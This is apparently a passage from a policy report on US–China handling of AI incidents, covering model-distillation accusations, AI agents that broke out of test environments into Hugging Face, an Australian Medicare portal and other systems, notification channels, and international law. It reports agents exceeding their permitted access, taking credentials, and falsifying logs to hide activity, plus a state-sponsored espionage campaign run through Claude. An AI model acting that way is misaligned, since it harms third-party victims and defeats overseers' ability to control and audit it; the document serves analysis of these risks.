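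The advisory adds detail, but less independent proof than its length suggests. Its account of MiniMax switching models within 24 hours repeats Anthropic's from February, and it also cites industry disclosures about the proxy networks. According to SecureWorld's summary, DeepSeek distilled a list of American models to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 that January. Either the charge concerns later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the list combines several campaigns.

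The agencies were cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that awareness is not direction, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. Washington can ask Beijing to investigate a company whose conduct Beijing merely knew about, but a claim that Beijing ordered the conduct would need much stronger proof and would probably end the conversation.

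### Kimi K3 and the calendar

The accusation against Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best test of these claims because it involves one teacher model, one student model and a short period. Moonshot released K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, and it beat the leading American models on at least one coding leaderboard. On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", referring to Claude Fable 5, the most powerful model that Anthropic sold to the public. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several methods of access to avoid detection. He also accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s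 Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS."

His dates are incomplete. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June (Harvey, *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), so it disabled the model for all customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day on Anthropic's own platforms, with the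 Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. The public could therefore use Fable for about three days in June and fifteen in July before K3 appeared, 37 days after Fable's first release.

That interval practically rules out the version of the charge in which Moonshot built K3 from the ground up on Fable's answers. The first and longest stage of training a model of that size, in which it learns from a huge body of text, must have started well before 9 June. A pseudonymous commentator on X claimed that K3 was already in internal testing by April or May, which would fit with an earlier start, but nobody has verified the claim.

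The interval doesn't rule out a smaller contribution near the end. Developers fine-tune a model after that first stage and can do so with far less data. A reseller network of 20,000 accounts could match the 100,000 prompts that Google counted in an afternoon, with only five questions from each account. Moonshot could have gathered answers in June, trained on them while Fable was offline, and gathered more in July. It could also have used Fable to grade K3's answers. Determining whether Moonshot did any of this would require its records, since the dates alone aren't enough.

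The dates also have no bearing on older Claude models. Anthropic's February figure of 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges predates Fable. So Xian had a good answer to the suggestion that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable, but none to the broader complaint that Moonshot has trained on Claude.

The public evidence mostly supports the broader complaint. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's responses statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which telling K3 that it was Claude did not change its style or behaviour. The post suggests that any Claude text in K3's training had merged into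 its ordinary personality. It also reports that K3's default safety behaviour matched Claude's, but so did that of other Western frontier models, which makes the match poor evidence of copying.

A model that calls itself Claude was very likely trained on text in which Claude gives its name. That text might have come from Moonshot's accounts, from another company's training data or from the many conversations with Claude that people post online. The text would look much the same whether Fable 5 or a model two years older produced it.

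Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the day of the accusation that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems. The September advisory repeated the Fable charge, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* counted 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly distilled. The press accounts give no dates for the Fable requests. A few timestamps from 9 to 12 June or after 1 July would support Kratsios's claim more than a longer list of models would.

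### China's reply

Beijing first responded directly in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), dated 27 July and translated by a Georgetown University research centre. The ministry said that Washington was politicising trade in technology and using baseless excuses to smear Chinese companies. It said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, and called them a double standard and "hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". It argued that Chinese and American models had come out extremely close together and that some Chinese models already led the world. It credited this success to years of basic research that combined self-reliance with open cooperation.

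The ministry then countered that, "as we understand it", many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training. It added that nearly 200 American startups had urged their government not to cut off Chinese open-source models, and that some large American multinationals regarded distillation as a widely used technique. It ended by promising to take "all measures necessary" against substantial harm to Chinese interests, and said it hoped for more dialogue on AI.

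Xian's argument from timing works only against the strongest version of the Fable charge. The argument from quality is somewhat better, because a student model that beats its teacher on a leaderboard must have learned something the teacher did not supply. The Information reported that Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the Arena leaderboards, thought K3 challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. But a company can do excellent original work and also distil. The Georgetown translators also pointed out that the ministry's denial fits poorly with its claim that everyone distils.

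The counter-charge is plausible, though the ministry gave no company names or figures. Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax publish the weights of many of their models, and the big American cloud providers offer those models to customers, so American developers can query them as much as they like. The Slop's *Washington warns every government Chinese AI theft*, a machine-written news summary and so a weak source, says the maker of the coding tool Cursor acknowledged building a product on a Moonshot model. If so, the company used an open model, which is different from distilling it.

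Even if the ministry is right, the two practices aren't equivalent. The American complaint is about false accounts and evasion of a ban on Chinese customers, and someone who downloads published weights doesn't need either. A comparable case would be an American company that broke a Chinese licence or lied to get an account. China would also have trouble proving its claim. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines leaves no record with the Chinese developer, so Moonshot would have no logs like Anthropic's.

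### A ladder of evidence

The evidence in these disputes runs from what anyone can observe to what only the accused company knows.

| Rung | Who can examine it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Similar abilities | Anyone | That distillation is possible | Whether the developer got there by its own work |
| 2. Similar wording, or a model that gives another's name | Anyone who can use the model | That the other model's text probably reached the training data | Which version, by what route and with whose permission |
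| 3. Suspicious traffic | The developer or cloud that served the requests | That somebody was harvesting answers | Who it was |
| 4. Account records, such as payments, network addresses and staff names | The same companies, and resellers | Which company probably asked | What it did with the answers |
| 5. Training files and logs | The accused company | Whether it trained on the answers, and when | How much the answers helped |

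The lowest level of evidence is very weak. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would a decision to focus limited computing power on useful skills.

Evidence on the second rung needs a control. K3 calling itself Claude is weak evidence until someone measures how often this happens with models whose developers never harvested Claude's outputs. Similarities in style also need a control, as the LessWrong comparison with other Western models showed.

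The problem on the third rung is false alarms. Honest customers can look like distillers, because companies that test models or run large business services also send repetitive questions in great volume. Anthropic says it has built classifiers that recognise distillation in its traffic, but it did not say how often they flag ordinary customers by mistake. Even a small error rate would matter. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its classifier catches every fraudulent account but wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. About 10,000 honest customers would be flagged, nearly a third of everyone on the list. The Next Web raises the same problem with one of the September recommendations, that companies quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers, because customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers without explanation.

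Account records reduce this problem because they add a different kind of fact, such as a payment card that links two hundred accounts. Anthropic says it had such records in February. In the K3 case, the public has seen evidence from only the first two rungs, though the US government says it has better evidence.

Even the accused company's logs wouldn't show how much it gained from distillation. According to CNAS, measuring that would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Without this measurement, a government can still ask whether a company broke the rules.

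### When to ask, and what the question gives away

A clarification request about distillation becomes useful at the fourth rung, where Washington can ask whether a named company's staff ran particular accounts on particular dates. Beijing has ways to find out, since Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the security services. According to a congressional committee that CNAS cites, some large resellers also send their traffic over the state-linked carriers China Telecom and China Unicom. The carriers' records could show that a request came from a company's offices, which the American logs often can't.

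Stolen weights would justify a question to Beijing much sooner than distillation would, since a distillation campaign that has run since 2024 rarely needs a same-day answer. One unexplained transfer to an address in China, matching the size of the model's weights, would be enough, because whoever has the file can copy it again within hours. Washington could ask Beijing to preserve the receiving server's records before anyone knew whether the thief was a company, a spy or a criminal.

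Beijing might not answer honestly, because confirming the charge could bring penalties on a Chinese company. Scott Bessent wrote in July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for companies that steal by distillation. The Entity List names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. The Commerce Department can add a company if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company threatens national security, and it can meet that standard with evidence well short of what would persuade Beijing. Beijing would have more reason to cooperate if Washington offered something in return, such as a promise not to list a company that stopped the distillation.

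Asking about suspected theft also carries risks for the accuser. Distillers who see a list of suspicious accounts can work out which of their other accounts went unnoticed. If the accuser explains how investigators connected the accounts, the distillers can see what to change, and a company that learns its staff's profiles gave it away will use different names next time. The evidence may also contain data from innocent customers whose requests passed through the same reseller. American law restricts what providers may disclose about customers' communications, and Amazon promises not to share its users' inputs with model developers.

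Intelligence may be the most sensitive part of the evidence. Kratsios described a platform inside Moonshot. Analysts might have inferred that it existed from how requests moved between routes in Anthropic's logs, but Kratsios may also have had an informant or an intercepted message, and detailed proof could expose either one.

Washington could reduce some of these drawbacks by adapting a technique that CNAS recommends for American companies, which is to exchange hashes of suspicious prompts. A hash is a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal the text. Washington could send Beijing a few hundred hashes and ask whether they matched anything in a company's files. Chinese investigators would learn nothing about prompts they didn't already have. But a simple hash changes completely if a single character of the prompt changes, and distillers use thousands of variations in wording.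 Also, only Beijing would know whether it had found a match.

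## Cyber incidents caused by AI agents

When an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, much of the evidence is on the victim's own machines, whereas in a distillation case the accused company holds the best evidence of what it did. The victim of an intrusion still can't easily tell whether anyone ordered it. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger for a US–China notification.

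### Three causes, similar logs

A state or a criminal may have directed the intrusion, or an AI agent may have exceeded what its operator allowed, for instance by breaking into a server to get statistics that a company had asked it to collect. In a state operation, an intelligence service or its contractor picks a target and uses AI to do some of the work. Criminals do the same for money. The cause affects what the victim's government can usefully ask for. An honest operator can hand over its records and foreign police can arrest a criminal, but a government that ordered the attack will probably deny it.

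Melanie Sisson of Brookings, also quoted by VOA, divides incidents more simply into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks. Some events fit both descriptions. For example, a spy agency's AI agent might, during a deliberate operation, enter a network that nobody told it to enter.

The best-documented state operation is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic said that a group had used Claude against about 30 targets around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group got into a small number of the targets. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025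 and spent the next ten days closing accounts, warning victims and informing the authorities. Some security researchers complained that it had published no technical traces that others could use to check the attribution.

Criminals have since automated more of the work. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers using AI agents had hit at least seven South Korean financial companies and accessed the personal data of 68,000 people, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. In November Google described a cyberattack that it thought was probably the first to be fully automated. According to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), the hackers attacked French media, entertainment and education websites, and had built agents that found software flaws and worked out how to exploit them without human help. Google called the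 hackers Russian-speaking because their technical documents were in Russian, but that is weak evidence of who they worked for.

A victim's logs record the intruder's commands but not the instruction behind them. The commands may not help much either, since agents use the same weak points as human hackers, such as exposed passwords and keys. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that only the operator's speed and autonomy are new.

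In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and used AI tools to reconstruct them within hours, which is about as much evidence as a victim could hope for. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it correctly said that an autonomous system had run the whole intrusion. It did not know which model was involved, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open model without restrictions. It called the intruder "the attacker" and went to the police. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible.

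An intruder's behaviour gives some clues. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had acted fairly cautiously. That fits an agent that has overstepped, but a competent spy would also be careful. The intruder's targets may be a better clue. OpenAI's agents wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test, which few spies or thieves would want, but they also collected passwords and keys that any spy would want.

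Canada faced the same uncertainty in November. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that on 25 November Canada's foreign ministry found a breach of its export-permit system, after officials noticed what looked like malicious activity using AI tools. The government did not identify the attackers. The breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*. BetaKit also reports that in early October the research organisation Transluce warned Canada of an apparent attempt by an AI system to break into Library and Archives Canada. A government could easily receive reports of a deliberate attack and of a research agent straying from its task within weeks of each other, and have to treat both as hostile until it knew more.

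### Who noticed, and when the victims heard

In 2026 several American companies disclosed that their agents had entered, or tried to enter, other people's systems.

| Victim | First access | Who noticed first | Victim heard from the company | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | 21 July | 16 July, from the victim |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | April at the earliest | Anthropic, on 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July |
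| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | May | Irregular, a testing firm, by late July | Date unpublished | 18 September |
| US government websites (OpenAI's agents) | Summer | OpenAI and Transluce | In the weeks before 25 September | 25 September |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI's agent) | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | Late September |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table that clearly found the intruder before the operator did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and went on to reach limited private data and many internal passwords and keys. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and published its account. According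 to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not managed to analyse it.

The episode prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In the most serious, the model took passwords and keys and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the third, a model compromised one company's application. All three intrusions were observable, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached before publication had not noticed them, although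 the earliest incident dated from April.

Google took longer to go public. Gemini entered three companies' networks in May during a test run by Irregular, which alerted Google in late July, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Google said it had informed the three companies and the federal authorities. It hadn't announced the intrusions because the model stopped when it identified its targets as real and, in Google's view, did no damage. The intrusions became public only when the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had until then been one of the few AI laboratories that had not disclosed such an incident.

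Meta had disclosed a similar breach. The Tribune reports that Irregular took part in the tests behind the Meta case and in similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. One contractor's mistake can therefore send several companies' agents into third parties' networks within a few months. A foreign government that saw only the intrusions might reasonably suspect a coordinated American campaign.

The agents' contacts with US government websites were less serious. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had collected public information from two websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, and from the Census Bureau. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* adds that one agent had used login details it found online to get the census data, and that others had posted SEC data on an online forum. Transluce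 found that an agent had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The agencies reported no loss of private information, and OpenAI said none of this was a breach.

Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice Department and at government sites in five states, "some of which is not clearly attributable to OpenAI", as quoted in Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). Attribution was therefore incomplete even though the agents left traces on the open web and the suspected company was cooperating. The work is also slow. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties and expected its review to take months, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI agents accessed US government sites*.

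### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the closest so far to a real test of cross-border notice, because a company in one country had to tell another country's government about an intrusion that the government had missed. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked access to some of the data, the agent broke in. It saw unpublished statistics and the names of internal files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records.

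This happened on 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. The email came 84 days after the incident, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes how officials handled the email, based on documents that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI sent it at 2.42 am to an address for public reports of security flaws. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and took the portal offline that evening. The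 prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

A government channel couldn't have shortened the first 55 days, when neither OpenAI nor Australia knew about the intrusion. Most of the time that could have been saved was in the next 29 days, between OpenAI's internal record and its email. But Washington could have passed on a warning in August only if OpenAI had given it one, and a channel between governments doesn't get companies to report incidents. That would take a company reporting law or a voluntary arrangement. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time validating and investigating the facts. A few days for that is reasonable, but four weeks seems long for a first warning that the company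 could have corrected later.

The channel would have helped most after 10 September, when a message from one government to another would probably have reached the Signals Directorate the same day, instead of five days later through the public inbox. The earlier warning could have mattered even though the agent had long since finished, because the flaw it had used stayed open for 88 days, until the portal went offline, and anyone else could have found it. However, a report from a foreign government might have made a minor flaw seem more serious than it was. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

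First accounts can also be incomplete. In September Marles said that the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites, including a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, appeared entirely normal. According to Vedomosti, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported in early October that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a New South Wales government site in June. OpenAI notified the authorities on 1 October, at least 93 days later. A notice should therefore be open to correction, and the sender should say which systems it has not yet checked.

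Australia is a close American ally, and its officials could call OpenAI's local staff. If the portal had been Chinese, its security team would have received an email in which an American AI company admitted breaking in and offered a briefing and evidence. The team might reasonably have suspected a trick to get it to open a file. A message through an official channel would at least have shown that the US government stood behind it, though Chinese officials would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

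### "Our agent did it and nobody ordered it"

A government told that a runaway AI agent caused an intrusion has to consider that the claim may be false, because an attacker caught in its network could say the same thing. A state that had secretly gained access to another country's power grid, for example, would have an obvious reason to blame a runaway agent.

A notice saying that an intrusion was an accident is weaker evidence if attackers would also send one. Suppose AI agents cause 100 intrusions, of which 70 are accidents and 30 are deliberate. Operators report half of the accidents, because they miss some and keep quiet about others, which gives 35 true notices. Attackers claim an accident in 60 per cent of the deliberate cases, which gives 18 false notices. A receiver who gets one of these 53 notices should therefore put the chance of an accident at about 66 per cent, slightly below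 the 70 per cent for all intrusions.

That is lower than the 70 per cent the receiver started with. A notice raises the probability that an event was an accident only if honest operators are more likely than attackers to send one, and in this example they are less likely. The absence of a notice would raise the probability slightly, because accidents make up 35 of the 47 unreported events, or 74 per cent.

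Suppose that the receiver expects the operator to hand over its logs and shut the agent down promptly. If this deters most false claims, so that attackers claim an accident only 10 per cent of the time, 3 of the 38 notices are false and the chance that a reported event was an accident rises to about 92 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of events that are accidents, *r* the share of accidents that operators report and *f* the share of attacks in which the attacker claims an accident, this chance is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

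| Accidents among all events | Accidents reported | Attackers claiming accident | Chance of accident after a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 60% | 66% |
| 70% | 50% | 10% | 92% |
| 70% | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 26% |
| 30% | 50% | 10% | 68% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The last two rows may be closer to how Washington and Beijing see each other, since each already suspects the other of constant hacking. A government that thinks only 30 per cent of intrusions are accidents would still have serious doubts after seeing good evidence. In the first three rows, deterring false claims raises a notice's credibility more than persuading more honest operators to report does.

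It is unclear whether logs could reduce false claims that much. A deliberate attacker's logs would also match the victim's, because its agent did send those commands. The attacker would only have to falsify the initial instruction. Matching logs therefore identify whose agent it was, but not whether anyone ordered the attack. The operator's records would be more convincing if an outside party, such as a cloud provider, had stored copies before the incident came to light.

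A genuine instruction to an AI system can make an accident look like a deliberate attack. In the Gemini case and one of Anthropic's, the testers had invented a target company that shared its name with a real one. The record that best explains the mistake would therefore show someone telling an AI system to break into a company with the victim's name.

The agent may also have tampered with the evidence. VOA, citing Reuters, says that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An honest operator could therefore unknowingly send false records to a foreign government, and appear to be lying when the victim compared them with its own.

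Outside examiners can help with all three problems. Fortune (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI behaviour, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face events at OpenAI's request, on the same day as OpenAI's own report. OpenAI limited their work to 7–13 July, and an American company chose the examiners, so Beijing might want its own experts involved if the victim were Chinese. Examiners could also run the same task again in a sealed environment to see how often the model oversteps. If it never did, that would cast doubt on the claim. But the examiners would need access to the model, which no developer is likely to give a rival state.

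A prompt shutdown is easier to check, because the victim can see whether the intruder has gone. A spy who stops also gives up access that may have taken months to gain, but a thief who has already copied the files he wanted loses nothing by stopping.

An operator can also be careless without having ordered an intrusion. Before OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that the models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A team at OpenAI had seen some of this behaviour in late May. A foreign government could accept that the intrusion was an accident and still ask why nobody had stopped the tests.

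### What a state owes when the harm comes from its territory

A government isn't automatically responsible for what a company on its soil does. The UN's International Law Commission completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001, and courts and governments widely cite them. Under them, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. On the published facts, the United States was not responsible for the break-in at the Medicare portal, because nothing suggests that any official directed OpenAI's agent. A government that runs the agent itself has a weaker claim that an incident was an accident. Under the articles, a state is responsible for its officials' conduct even when they disobey instructions, and it would struggle to argue that software they use should be treated more leniently.

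A state may also be at fault for failing to act. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The court said a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers call the resulting duty to take reasonable steps to prevent such use "due diligence".

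States disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said it does. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice, or enough evidence that states feel legally bound, to support a general duty of this kind. The United Kingdom takes a similar view of cyber activity. In 2015 and 2021, UN expert groups that included both the United States and China agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful cyber acts.

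The disagreement affects how a victim state may retaliate. International law allows countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, only against a state that has broken international law. If due diligence is binding, a government that knows about a private company's rogue agent and does nothing has broken the law, and the victim may take countermeasures against it. If due diligence is only a norm, the victim can complain, expel diplomats or impose lawful sanctions, but it can't take countermeasures on this ground. The United States has an interest in treating due diligence as only a norm as long as so many of the companies whose agents misbehave are American.

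Even the states that accept the duty would probably not apply it to every incident. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding 2017 study by international lawyers, limits the duty to operations with serious adverse consequences for the other state. The Medicare breach would fall well short of that threshold. Under the majority view in the manual, a state also need not monitor its networks for harm that it doesn't know about. The duty would therefore not cover an incident that the company knows about but its government doesn't, and the US government might not have known in August. The Corfu judgment supports a duty to warn of a continuing danger, and a known flaw in a hospital server arguably remains one after the agent has gone.

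A clarification request can supply the missing knowledge. Once Australia or China has told the United States that an agent on American servers is attacking its systems, the United States can no longer say it was unaware. That gives the receiving government some reason to avoid opening the message. The UN group tried to reduce this problem in its 2021 report, which said that the affected state should notify the state from which the activity comes, and that the notified state should acknowledge the message and help establish the facts. The report added that acknowledging a notice does not mean agreeing with its contents, and that receiving one does not make a state responsible.

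Attackers may operate through another country's territory. In the campaign Anthropic reported in 2025, the alleged Chinese operators used an American company's model against organisations in several countries. A victim's government would have had reason to ask the US government for the company's records and the Chinese government to stop the people behind the accounts.

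## Probing and testing of critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power grids, water supplies, hospitals, telephone networks and banks. American law defines it by the harm that would follow if a system stopped working. China's 2021 regulations also count systems whose data could do serious harm if leaked. A spy who copies a telephone company's records without breaking anything has therefore harmed critical infrastructure under the Chinese definition, but not clearly under the American one.

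A government can alarm a rival by probing the rival's infrastructure for weaknesses or by testing its own with staged attacks and failures.

### Spies and saboteurs leave similar traces

| Activity | What the intruder does | What the defender can see |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Sends requests to many machines to learn what software they run and whether it has known flaws | Requests from unfamiliar addresses |
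| Espionage | Gets in and copies information | Stolen passwords in use, hidden software, data leaving |
| Pre-positioning | Gets in and keeps hidden access in order to disrupt the system later | Stolen passwords in use, hidden software, sometimes data leaving |
| Disruption | Stops or damages the service | A service that has failed |

Scanning, espionage and pre-positioning for sabotage can look the same to a defender. Spies and saboteurs both look for a machine with a known flaw, get in and try to stay hidden. A scan alone reveals even less than a break-in, since security companies and researchers routinely scan the whole internet. Spies and saboteurs differ in what they plan to do later, and the victim's machines may hold no evidence of that. In an August 2025 alert about espionage, for example, CISA (2025) warned of Chinese hackers seeking "persistent, long-term access" to infrastructure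 networks, which could also describe preparation for sabotage.

An intruder's choice of target and the data it copies can help show whether it is spying or preparing an attack. A water utility has few secrets worth stealing, so a foreign intelligence service that stays in its network for years probably wants something else. Dragos (2026), a company that sells security for industrial systems, reported that hackers were mapping control loops, the circuits of sensors and controllers that keep a pressure or a voltage steady. An intruder would need such a map to disrupt a plant, but usually not for ordinary spying.

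AI agents make these judgements harder mainly because they can learn from a failed attempt and choose a better one. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that this undermines layered defence, in which no single barrier has to hold. Suppose a utility has four barriers and each stops nine attempts in ten. An attacker who must start again after every failure needs 10,000 attempts on average, while one who can keep each gain and work on the next barrier needs about 40. Any increase in the volume of scanning matters less, because that volume was already enormous. QTFY, a Chinese hacking group, had a platform that handled more than two million scanning and break-in tasks on one day in 2024, or about 23 a second.

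Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, added in April 2026 that the risk of AI boosting China's intrusions was so far "more hypothetical than realized". The Hugging Face break-in has since made the general danger from agents less hypothetical, but there is still little public evidence of Chinese AI attacking American utilities. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) asserts that Chinese AI systems are powering cyber campaigns against US infrastructure, but its summary supports this with a press release from two senators and an evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

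If days pass between a scan and a break-in, the scan serves as a warning and the victim's government has time to request clarification. An AI agent can scan and break in during a single session, which may leave no time for a request. Governments also can't ask about millions of scans a day, and some probes may have no purpose, as when OpenAI's agents strayed into government websites.

### Washington's case: Volt Typhoon and QTFY

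Volt Typhoon is the American name for a Chinese hacking group that broke into power, water, transport and communications companies. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI said with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning itself to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. They said it had kept access to some victims for at least five years, and its choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. It had also taken diagrams of electrical switching equipment. According to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, the hackers spent 300 days inside part of the US electric grid in 2023.

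This is good circumstantial evidence of purpose, but not proof, because the agencies inferred the plan from the targets and the stolen files. The accusation did not involve AI. Chinese officials have blamed a criminal gang or accused the US government of inventing the threat.

QTFY is harder to classify. On 26 August 2026, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure*, by the FBI, NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, attributed the group to Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a private company that does business with units of China's Ministry of State Security. The agencies published 23 dated examples of QTFY's activity since 2018. Eight describe a scan followed by a failed attempt to break in, with targets including a power company, a children's hospital and election systems. In 2021 the group installed remote-control software, which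 could be used equally well for spying or sabotage, on energy systems in Taiwan. In May 2024 it stole data from more than 300 organisations.

The agencies did not say whether QTFY's customers wanted information or the ability to cause damage. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) calls QTFY's platforms cyberespionage systems, although the official title stresses critical infrastructure. On AI, the agencies wrote only that the group had been "heavily researching and integrating" it for two years, and gave no example.

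The advisory gives many details that others can check, including the company's name, hundreds of network addresses and the flaws the hackers used. It also contains mistakes, such as a "first seen" date for one address of July 2027, ten months after publication. The agencies told readers to investigate the addresses before blocking them, which would be sensible advice for a foreign government too.

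Washington published the evidence and seized the internet domains the platforms depended on, though it could have asked Beijing about a named company and specific dates. These actions probably did more immediate good than a question would have, but the effect may not last. Uren reports that after US authorities disrupted a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon used, a sister network more than doubled in size. The Chinese embassy answered the QTFY charges by accusing Washington of using cybersecurity to denigrate China, according to TVB News' *US* (2026).

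### Beijing's case: the Winter Games and the time centre

China makes similar accusations. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted in February. The police said the hackers had targeted the athletes' registration system, as well as energy, transport, water and telecommunications organisations in the surrounding province. A Chinese government centre counted about 270,000 attacks on the Games' systems from abroad, nearly two thirds of them from American IP addresses.

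Those addresses are weak evidence against the NSA, because the police also said that the agency had hidden behind rented servers in Europe and Asia. If so, the American addresses could have belonged to anyone. The police made a much more specific claim by naming three individuals, but did not show publicly how they had identified them.

Chinese investigators told state media that AI seemed to have written some of the attack code in this case, and that it could produce new code during an attack. Outsiders can't assess these claims from a description. Even if they are true, they do little to identify the culprit, since criminals can also use AI to write code.

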